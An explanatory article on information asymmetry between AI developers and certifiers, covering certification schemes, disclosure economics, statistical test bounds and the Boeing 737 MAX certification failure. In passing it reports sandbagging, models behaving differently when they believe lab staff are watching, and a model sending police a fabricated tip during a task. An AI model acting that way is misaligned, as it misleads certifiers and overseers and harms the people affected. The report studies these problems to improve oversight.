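# Information asymmetry between applicants and certifiers in AI safety certification

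## What AI certification involves and what only the applicant knows

In AI safety certification, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, and declares in writing that it meets a stated set of requirements. Customers, insurers and governments who can't examine the system themselves can rely on the declaration instead. Certificates do the same job for kitchen appliances, factory quality control and university graduates. An employer who didn't observe a graduate's studies, for example, can still infer something from the degree. *AI Certification*, Seth Baum's summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute of a 2021 paper by Peter Cihon and three co-authors, describes reducing information asymmetries as a primary role of certification. An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

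With AI, the certifier is an outsider too. It has to learn about the system before it can inform anyone else, and most of what it can learn comes from the applicant.

### The parties and the procedure

The applicant is the company that asks for a certificate or submits to an assessment. The certifier is the body that grants or refuses the certificate. It can be a government agency or a private organisation under the product-certification standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2012). The auditor gathers and judges the evidence. Some certifiers do their own auditing, and others leave it to a separate firm.

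Together, ISO's definitions describe a certificate as a third party's statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces these definitions in *Attestation* and *Certification*. A certificate conveys assurance but gives no legal guarantee of its own. Because it covers what has been demonstrated, the certifier vouches for what the evidence showed, and a fact that never entered the file can't affect the decision.

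The general sequence, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025) lays out in draft, is to select what to examine and gather evidence on it, then to review the evidence and decide, and afterwards to keep watch. The European Union's AI Act has a concrete version, and the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the text. The applicant files with a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale. It may choose which one. Along with the technical documentation it must send a written declaration that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body, according to the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. (Presumably this is to stop companies from trying one examiner after another until somebody says yes.)

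The notified body then examines the company's quality management system (its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI) and, separately, the documentation for the particular AI system. It sends the applicant a decision with reasons. The notified body then carries out surveillance, and if the company proposes to change anything it approved, it examines the changes and decides again.

Nearly everything in that sequence goes through the applicant, who writes the documentation and is usually the first to know when something has changed.

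### Where this happens for AI

Product assessment before sale is the closest AI comes to traditional certification, because the law requires it, a designated examiner carries it out, and the product passes or fails. But according to the German testing organisation VDE, providers in most of the Act's listed high-risk categories check their own systems without a notified body.

Most outside reviews of frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability, have so far ended in a report and not a certificate. An outside group tests a model, or reads the company's own risk assessment, and writes up what it found. There is no agreed list of requirements to certify against. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reported that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails.

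*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from more than two dozen organisations, gives the most thorough description of this practice. It calls for auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify companies' safety claims and evaluate their practices against standards. Such auditing, it says, "does not yet exist". In December 2025 most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A few government institutes had deeper access. When developers did share non-public information, they usually used confidential, ad hoc contracts and could substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

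Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Companies can also buy a certificate that no law requires. The best established is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to govern its AI work. An accredited certifier audits these against the standard's clauses and 38 listed controls and issues a certificate for three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to TrustAtlas' *ISO 42001*. The certifier is supposed to be independent, and DQS, which issues these certificates, says in *ISO 42001 Explained* that it assesses the management system and does not design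 it. But the standard concerns the organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", as SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* puts it. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while selling a model that no outsider has tested.

AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, with annual audits and quarterly technical retests. According to Sensiba, a firm that sells such audits, an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which is much more than black-box access. The agent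 must also face thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate, Sensiba says. KPMG's agent platform, aIQ Capture, received a certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including some for invented answers and some for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read (KPMG, 2026).

The weak points of AIUC-1 are in how it divides decisions and roles. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent, and which of its tools and data flows, the certificate will cover. The applicant also picks the auditor. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps applicants find and close gaps during certification, which is the sort of help DQS says a certifier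 should not give. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would pay for losses on the agents they insure. That argument is fair in principle, but the scheme only began in 2025, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

The two schemes also show why it helps to distinguish between "auditor" and "certifier". The assessment firm Schellman issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates itself, but for AIUC-1 it only collects the evidence and writes the report.

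### What the certifier does not see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that professional standards expect a firm's internal auditors to have unrestricted access to its data, records, systems, property and personnel. An outside certifier starts with no such access, and six things in particular are hard for it to see.

An applicant knows what data its model was trained on, but a certifier may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, notes that companies usually limit what they share about their training data and how they processed it. It also cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, it may never have learned the answer, or it may have learned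 it and then been trained to refuse. The second case is more dangerous because a user might bypass the refusal, and a certifier who can't see the data may not be able to tell which case applies.

Failed or discarded tests are even harder to spot, because nothing in a file of good results shows that others are missing. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Suppose a system has a one-in-five chance of passing a safety test on any run. A company that runs the test ten times has about an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. If it files only that pass, the certifier won't see the failed runs.

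The applicant also knows how thoroughly it tested the model. A report that a model could not plan a cyberattack might rest on weeks of work by experts with good tools, or on an afternoon of simple questions. The computing budget matters too, because current models do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power to work towards an answer. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous ability can easily get one by testing half-heartedly.

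According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Brundage and colleagues add that some customers may get versions with fewer guardrails. A certifier that tests the public product learns little about the internal systems or these customer versions.

Past incidents can be nearly invisible from outside. In *Safe, as They See It*, Brinsa (2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that it had seen someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank and a spam filter caught the message, so the police had only another anonymous piece of spam. Anthropic was the party best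 placed to connect it with an AI model.

Finally, the applicant knows what has changed since testing. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them, and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, an auditor might test a model that only answers questions, and the developer might then connect it to tools that let it run code or send email. Quarterly retests, as in AIUC-1, limit how long such changes can go untested to about three months.

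These six items call for two different kinds of remedy. Training data, internal models and past incidents are hidden facts. They already exist when the applicant files, so a certifier can learn them by asking the right questions and getting honest answers. The effort put into testing and the changes made afterwards are hidden actions, which the applicant takes or neglects to take unobserved. No document filed with the application can show what the company will later do to its model. Discarded tests involve both, since rerunning a test until it gives a good result is an action and the bad results left over are facts.

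### Three gaps

More documentation does not necessarily close the gap between applicant and certifier. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done either way. He argues that auditors need access to people and an audit team whose expertise matches the development team's role for role.

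A second gap lies between the certifier and the public, because an auditor may be able to publish only some of what it learns. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies with a right to publish. Anthropic could first redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such power reveals the company's real intentions, and the law professor Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public versions as long as the company's board, and in some cases regulators, get the full text.

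Readers can also misunderstand a report from which nothing has been removed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells assessments, so she has an interest in the matter, but the worry is reasonable for any certificate whose scope the applicant chose.

Some facts about a model are unknown to both the certifier and the applicant that developed it. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was led to believe it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the person was supposedly an AI lab employee, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the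 person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible".

Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, separating information asymmetries, where developers know things that outsiders do not, from gaps in scientific understanding, where nobody knows. The information asymmetries include what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting intellectual property and security. Outsiders can't simply rebuild a leading model to check, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

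The scientific gaps are about as serious. Researchers often can't trace how an input leads to a particular output, and they can't give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Tests before release poorly predict behaviour after it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer could share all of those scores in good faith and the certifier would still miss the problem.

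In practice, a certifier may not know whether the developer has information it lacks or whether neither of them knows the answer. For example, a model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them, because the developer made little effort to draw them out, or because the model did worse under test than it would elsewhere. Researchers have observed this last pattern, known as sandbagging, in experiments. Full records from the developer would show a lack of effort, but they might not reveal sandbagging, because the developer may not know about it either.

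## What economic and statistical models predict about certificates

Formal models leave out the facts that nobody knows. In these models, the applicant knows how good its system is, the certifier doesn't, and both reason well about each other. Real companies and certifiers fit these assumptions only loosely, but the models quantify how much a certificate is worth and how fast that worth disappears when the applicant controls the evidence.

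### When buyers can't tell good from bad

Most of this work goes back to Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. Autor's lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004) gives a numerical version. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon, or bad car, is worth $1,000. Owners would sell a good car for $1,600 and a lemon for $800, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. But only the owner knows which kind a car is. If half the cars are lemons, a buyer will offer at most the average value, $1,500. Owners of good cars want $1,600, so they withdraw. Buyers anticipate this, so they offer no more than $1,000 and only lemons sell. At these prices, good cars stay on the market only if lemons make up at most 40 per cent of the total.

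The result is worse in Akerlof's own example, where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars they value at 1 or less. Those cars are worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

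A careful AI developer is in the same position as the good car's owner, because it spends more on safety and can't charge for it. Akerlof counted such losses in the cost of dishonesty, which includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonest sellers drive away. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) similarly argues that uncertainty about risk keeps large companies from adopting AI, and reports that AI vendors have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up their sales.

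Akerlof named several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences, and certificates of skill from the high school diploma to the Nobel Prize. But the certifier has to be credible. In his example, employers' distrust of a bad school also hurts its able students. By the same logic, a certificate that buyers distrust doesn't help the careful developer who earned it.

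### Why silence can be bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman makes an argument that seems to make the certifier's job easy. Suppose a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or say that it holds "at least" some number, but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller can foresee the buyer's reasoning, and so may as well tell the whole truth.

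Suppose AI systems' scores on a safety test are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer can prove its score for free. The certifier treats a silent developer as average, which at first means 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The average among silent developers then drops to 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose as well, and the average falls to 12.5. After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 1 are still silent. Autor calls this the full-disclosure principle and describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. Here good products lower the price of bad ones, which is the opposite of what happens in a lemons market. Which outcome occurs depends on whether sellers have a credible and cheap way to prove what they know.

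If that were the whole story, certifiers would need no powers to demand documents. A ban on lying would be enough.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party gives information to a decision-maker. One of his examples was a regulated firm and its regulator. The result rests on the demanding condition that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. Milgrom wrote that, in effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which a certifier of AI systems usually cannot do.

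### Where the argument breaks down

The argument fails if the applicant can't prove its claims. Grossman restricted it to statements that an outsider can check at negligible cost, such as a diamond's weight. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world has disclosed nothing, because nobody can say what "best" means, and the same is true of an applicant who claims that its model is "safe".

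Grossman proposed warranties for such cases. A carmaker may be unable to prove that it builds cars well, but anyone can see when a car breaks down, so the carmaker can promise to pay if that happens. If the payment covers the buyer's whole loss, the buyer no longer needs to know the quality, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller that offers less. The insurance that comes with AIUC-1 certification works on a related principle. But a warranty works only if someone notices the event it covers and can trace it to the product, and the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows how easily an AI incident can go unnoticed and untraced. The seller must also be able to afford the payment, which no company could after a big enough disaster.

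Disclosure can also cost too much. Suppose proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. Developers below 20 then stay silent, and the certifier, who can't tell them apart, treats them all as 10s. (A developer at exactly 20 is indifferent, since it nets 10 either way.) Some of the cost may be in trade secrets. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information "proprietary" if releasing it would reduce a firm's cash flows, and explains selective disclosure partly by it. An applicant that refuses to describe its training data may be hiding a defect or protecting a secret, and the certifier can't tell which from the refusal. An audit fee could also shut out a small developer whose product is safe but unprofitable. In Autor's example of a market for paintings, a $5,000 appraisal shuts out every painting worth less than $10,000 to its owner, genuine or not.

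The failure that matters most for AI is doubt about whether the applicant has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold news when disclosing it would do their firm no commercial harm. The explanation used in later models is that outsiders can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that managers in this position disclose only news that is good enough.

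Suppose, in the safety-score example, that half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. The certifier can't assume the worst about a silent developer, because it might be an untested one with an average system. In equilibrium, every developer that scored below about 41 stays silent and is indistinguishable from an untested one. If nine in ten developers have run the test, the cut-off drops to about 24. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found the same tendency in a model of investors, with firms withholding less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has any information.

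A certifier gains something from knowing that a test took place, even if it never sees the result. A rule that requires developers to disclose all their test results but doesn't require them to test could make things worse, because a developer worried about the results would be safest not testing.

Finally, somebody has to read the disclosures and draw the right conclusion from what is missing. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) cites a 2003 paper by Fishman and Hagerty, which showed that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers don't understand it, and that mandatory disclosure can then leave people better off. Experts have limits too. Milgrom modelled a seller who has many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A certifier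 could sensibly read an applicant's file the same way, but only if it knew how many pieces of data exist. Milgrom suggested making that number uncertain in a future model but did not pursue it.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

The models so far assume that the certifier acts in the public interest. Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* instead asks what a monopoly certifier would reveal if it only wanted to make money. This certifier examines products perfectly and never lies. It chooses a fee and a rule for what to publish, and under some conditions the most profitable rule is to publish nothing.

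If buyers pay a dollar for each point of quality they expect, a certifier that publishes exact scores for the same range of developers earns the most by charging $25. Only developers who score above 50 buy the certificate, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per developer in the market.

If the certifier instead publishes only the names of the developers that applied, and buyers assume the worst of any developer that didn't, every developer has to apply, including the bad ones. The certified group then averages 50, so a certificate is worth $50 to each developer and the certifier can charge that much. It earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. Where some products are too bad to be worth selling, a monopolist certifier may reveal only that a product is good enough to sell.

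Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure, but his model assumes that they all examine honestly. When applicants choose and pay their examiner, competition might reward leniency instead, and field studies of auditor payment are a better guide to that than the theory. If nearly every applicant holds a bare "certified" mark, the certifier could be incompetent, corrupt, or honest but disclosing only what is most profitable.

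### Testing ten times and reporting once

Selective disclosure does harm even when every submitted result is genuine. Suppose 80 of 100 AI systems are safe, and a test passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If each system takes the test once, 76 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones pass, so about 97 per cent of the certified systems are safe.

If every applicant runs the test ten times in private and submits the best result, practically all 80 safe systems pass. An unsafe system has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of failing all ten runs, so it passes 65 per cent of the time, and 13 of the 20 unsafe systems get a certificate. The share of certified systems that are safe drops to about 86 per cent.

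| Private runs per applicant | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified | Share of certified systems that are safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.0 | 2.0 | 97.4% |
| 2 | 79.8 | 3.8 | 95.5% |
| 5 | 80.0 | 8.2 | 90.7% |
| 10 | 80.0 | 13.0 | 86.0% |
| 20 | 80.0 | 17.6 | 82.0% |

A buyer who ignored certificates and picked a system at random would get a safe one 80 per cent of the time. A certificate raises that chance by 17 percentage points with one honest test, but by 6 points with ten private runs.

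The certificate becomes less reliable because the applicant can leave out results, not because it runs extra tests. If the certifier saw all ten results and required at least eight passes, about 79 of the 80 safe systems would qualify, and an unsafe system would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of qualifying.

The calculation assumes that each run is a fresh draw. If a system got the same result every time, rerunning the test would gain the applicant nothing, although it could still test ten slightly different versions and submit the one that passed. (Real cases of repeated private testing come up in the section on what developers disclose.)

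### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the certifier runs the tests itself and sees no failures. How safe is the system? If it fails at a true rate p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

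A run of 300 tests without a failure supports a claim that the system fails at most 1 per cent of the time, and a run of 3,000 supports a claim of at most 0.1 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

Even this modest claim depends on several assumptions, and the applicant often knows better than the certifier whether they hold. The test cases must be independent random draws from the situations the system will meet in use. The scorer must recognise failures. The system must behave the same way under test as elsewhere, which rules out sandbagging, and the developer must not change it afterwards. The evidence must also include every test result. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests in a batch, but a developer that runs ten such batches has about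 a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one without failures to submit.

The bound also applies only to average use, so it does not cover someone searching for the one input that breaks the system. Theoretical results show that queries alone cannot find every deliberately planted flaw.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, try to build a certification scheme on statistics of this kind. They object that AI laws demand acceptable risk without giving a number for it. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which it applies. A tester then calculates an upper limit on the system's failure rate using only black-box access, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the permitted rate.

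One testing tool starts from a single input, such as a photograph, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tool can estimate from the curve's tail how often an alteration would cause a mistake, including mistakes too rare to show up in the sample. A companion tool repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

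The first step is the best part of the proposal. The authority publicly sets both the scope and the pass mark before testing begins, whereas AIUC-1 leaves the scope to the applicant. An outsider can then rerun the test against the same numbers, which matters a lot because Levy and Perl expect the developer to do the original testing.

Levy and Perl's target would be hard to verify by sampling. They borrow it from aviation, which allows a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. They point out that a developer can use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate in advance how many samples it needs. For a rate of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 2.3 billion billion, which would take about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. The clean-record bound is far less demanding but would still require 4.6 billion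 tests without a failure.

The bell-curve shortcut is also not accurate enough to close the gap. In one check on a language model with typing errors in its input, the tool estimated robustness at 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than the failure rate the scheme is supposed to certify. Language model scores under this kind of noise also often fail the test for a bell curve, and the formal guarantee does not hold when they do.

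Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores behave as the method requires, and flagging the rest as uncertified. That is honest, but the certificate could end up covering only the easy cases. Their worked example, an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, is a proof of concept and did not certify a deployed system. The scheme makes more sense for ordinary failure rates of about one in a thousand than for the much lower rates required in aviation.

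### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines which requirements a regulator could enforce with only black-box access to AI systems, when companies know more than the regulator and will exploit that advantage. In the model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the company can earn, up to a cap, based on how its system performs on test data. The regulator wants only compliant companies to enter, so every compliant company must expect a profit and every non-compliant company must expect to earn no more than its fee.

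The simplest licence pays the cap for a pass and nothing for a fail. One experiment uses a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. A company whose system passes at most 6 per cent of the time can then expect to receive at most 15, which is no more than the fee, so it has no reason to enter.

This suggests charging a fee for each attempt to discourage repeated testing. In the example of the 100 systems, an unsafe system passes 10 per cent of the time. If the certifier charges a tenth of the certificate's value per attempt, the owner of an unsafe system gains nothing on average, however often it tries, while the owner of a safe system still gains. But the certifier has to run every attempt that counts, because the fee doesn't deter applicants who can test privately for free and submit their best result.

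The main theorem of Singh and colleagues is that a menu with the desired effect exists if and only if the non-compliant patterns of results form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant, and "closed" means, roughly, that borderline cases do too.

A company can comply with a rule by mixing models that each break it. Suppose a rule requires a system to be right at least 60 per cent of the time for each of two groups of people. Model A is right 90 per cent of the time for the first group and 50 per cent for the second, and model B is the other way round, so both break the rule. A company that sends each request to A or B with equal probability gets 70 per cent for both groups and complies.

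The regulator cannot offer a licence that is profitable for the mixture but not for A or B, because a licence's average payoff for the mixture is the average of its payoffs for A and B. If the regulator makes every licence unprofitable for both A and B, it also shuts out the mixture, which is a compliant company.

Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way round the rule that doesn't improve the underlying models. That seems a little harsh in this example, since both groups do get 70 per cent. But the regulator has the same problem whether the mixture is a trick or an improvement.

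Safety standards consist largely of checklists, which often have this problem. A regulator may be able to enforce each item separately but not the whole list, because a system breaks the rule by failing any one item, and the set of all such systems is usually not convex. However, the theorem covers only requirements on measured performance, not items such as whether a company has an incident plan.

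Singh and colleagues propose two solutions. The regulator can treat all mixtures of non-compliant systems as non-compliant, but this turns away some companies that meet the original rule. Or it can replace the rule with one that satisfies the theorem, such as a minimum for the weighted average across groups. The regulator can enforce this minimum, but a system could then do badly for a small group and make up for it elsewhere, which may be what the original rule was meant to prevent.

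In a simulation, a regulator that compared a company's results with three forbidden patterns one at a time licensed a company that had blended all three, but a regulator that also tested against the blends did not. In another experiment, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on photographs in which 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water. A model trained in the ordinary way often relied on the background and could not earn back its fee of 15, while one trained to resist that shortcut reached the cap of 250.

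Singh and colleagues stress that these are incentives, not physical barriers. They work when a company knows how its system will perform and acts on expected profit. But an overconfident developer with an unsafe model might still pay the fee and enter in good faith.

### When the certificate is accurate and few people understand it

In Zhang and colleagues' model, certificates are always truthful, but only some users can understand them. They treat AI as a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using it. For example, someone who gets a fluent legal answer with a made-up citation may never find out.

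Two firms compete in the model. Each can offer a cheap, fast system or a more reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and requires an initial investment. A firm that builds the reliable system can also pay for certification, and the more it spends, the more users understand how good the system is.

In a hypothetical example, better reliability is worth $30 to each user, the delay costs each user $3, and the reliable system costs $5 more per user to run. Switching would create $22 of value per user, before the initial investment. But if only 20 per cent of users understand the certificate, the average user sees a benefit of $6, less $3 for the delay, and will pay only $3 more, which doesn't cover the extra running cost. More than about 27 per cent of users would have to understand the certificate for the better system to be profitable. If raising the share that far costs too much, both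 firms sell the unreliable system. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap and show that it can be the only stable outcome even when society would be better off with one reliable provider.

In the model, standardised certificates help by increasing the number of users who understand them. A minimum standard bans the unreliable system, which suits medical uses better than brainstorming. Liability makes the unreliable system more expensive to sell, and it works even if no user understands the certificates, as long as someone can trace the harm to the firm.

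Zhang and colleagues also suggest combining remedies, for example by reducing the liability of firms that pass certification or an audit. This is fairly safe in their model, because certificates are never wrong. In the example with ten private test runs, it would protect the developers of 13 unsafe systems from some liability. A regulator would need good reason to trust a certificate before reducing its holder's liability.

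### What the models leave open

All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. The repeated-testing example assumed that 80 of 100 systems were safe. If 99 were safe, ten private runs would lower the share of certified systems that are safe only from 99.9 to 99.3 per cent, and hardly anyone would need to worry. If 50 were safe, the share would fall from about 90 to 61 per cent. To know which case applies, someone would need to be able to tell safe systems from unsafe ones without relying on the test.

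The models can't establish how people actually behave. It takes experiments to find out whether certifiers treat a missing result as bad news or barely notice that it's missing, and field studies to find out whether auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. Most of the disclosure models also assume that an applicant with a bad system knows it's bad, which isn't always true of AI developers.

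## Three failed certifications in aviation, cars and medical devices

Official investigations, unlike formal models, can show how real companies kept facts from their certifiers. Boeing did not tell the responsible officials everything it knew about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The French company PIP filled breast implants with an unapproved gel. All three companies held valid certificates at the time. A remedy that would have worked in one case would probably have failed in the others.

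### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It activated based on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

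On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The fullest account of the certification is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report quotes Boeing's emails and design documents at length, and other official reviews reached the same conclusion about how badly Boeing and the FAA communicated.

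In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing cited the result in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, and no rule required it to. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, the same engineer raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had considered the problem and decided that pilots could handle it with familiar procedures.

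That engineer was also supposed to represent the FAA. The agency authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The committee documented four cases in which these representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests. In 2013, for example, one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

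The FAA did know that MCAS existed. Boeing says it repeatedly told the agency about the system by name and called it new, and that FAA staff saw the final version in flight tests. However, the information didn't reach everyone who needed it. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed. (The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it either.)

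The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification. Its files on the MAX included 88 "issue papers" on particular features, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The panel thought the technical staff would probably have required an issue paper if they had fully understood the system.

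Even so, an FAA draft review after the first crash found no breach of the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process, although the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed the process would have passed the company.

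The facts came out only after two crashes, and the FAA didn't ground the aircraft after the first. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

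Congress changed the law in December 2020. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* now requires applicants to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also report any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have submitted. A company that knowingly breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

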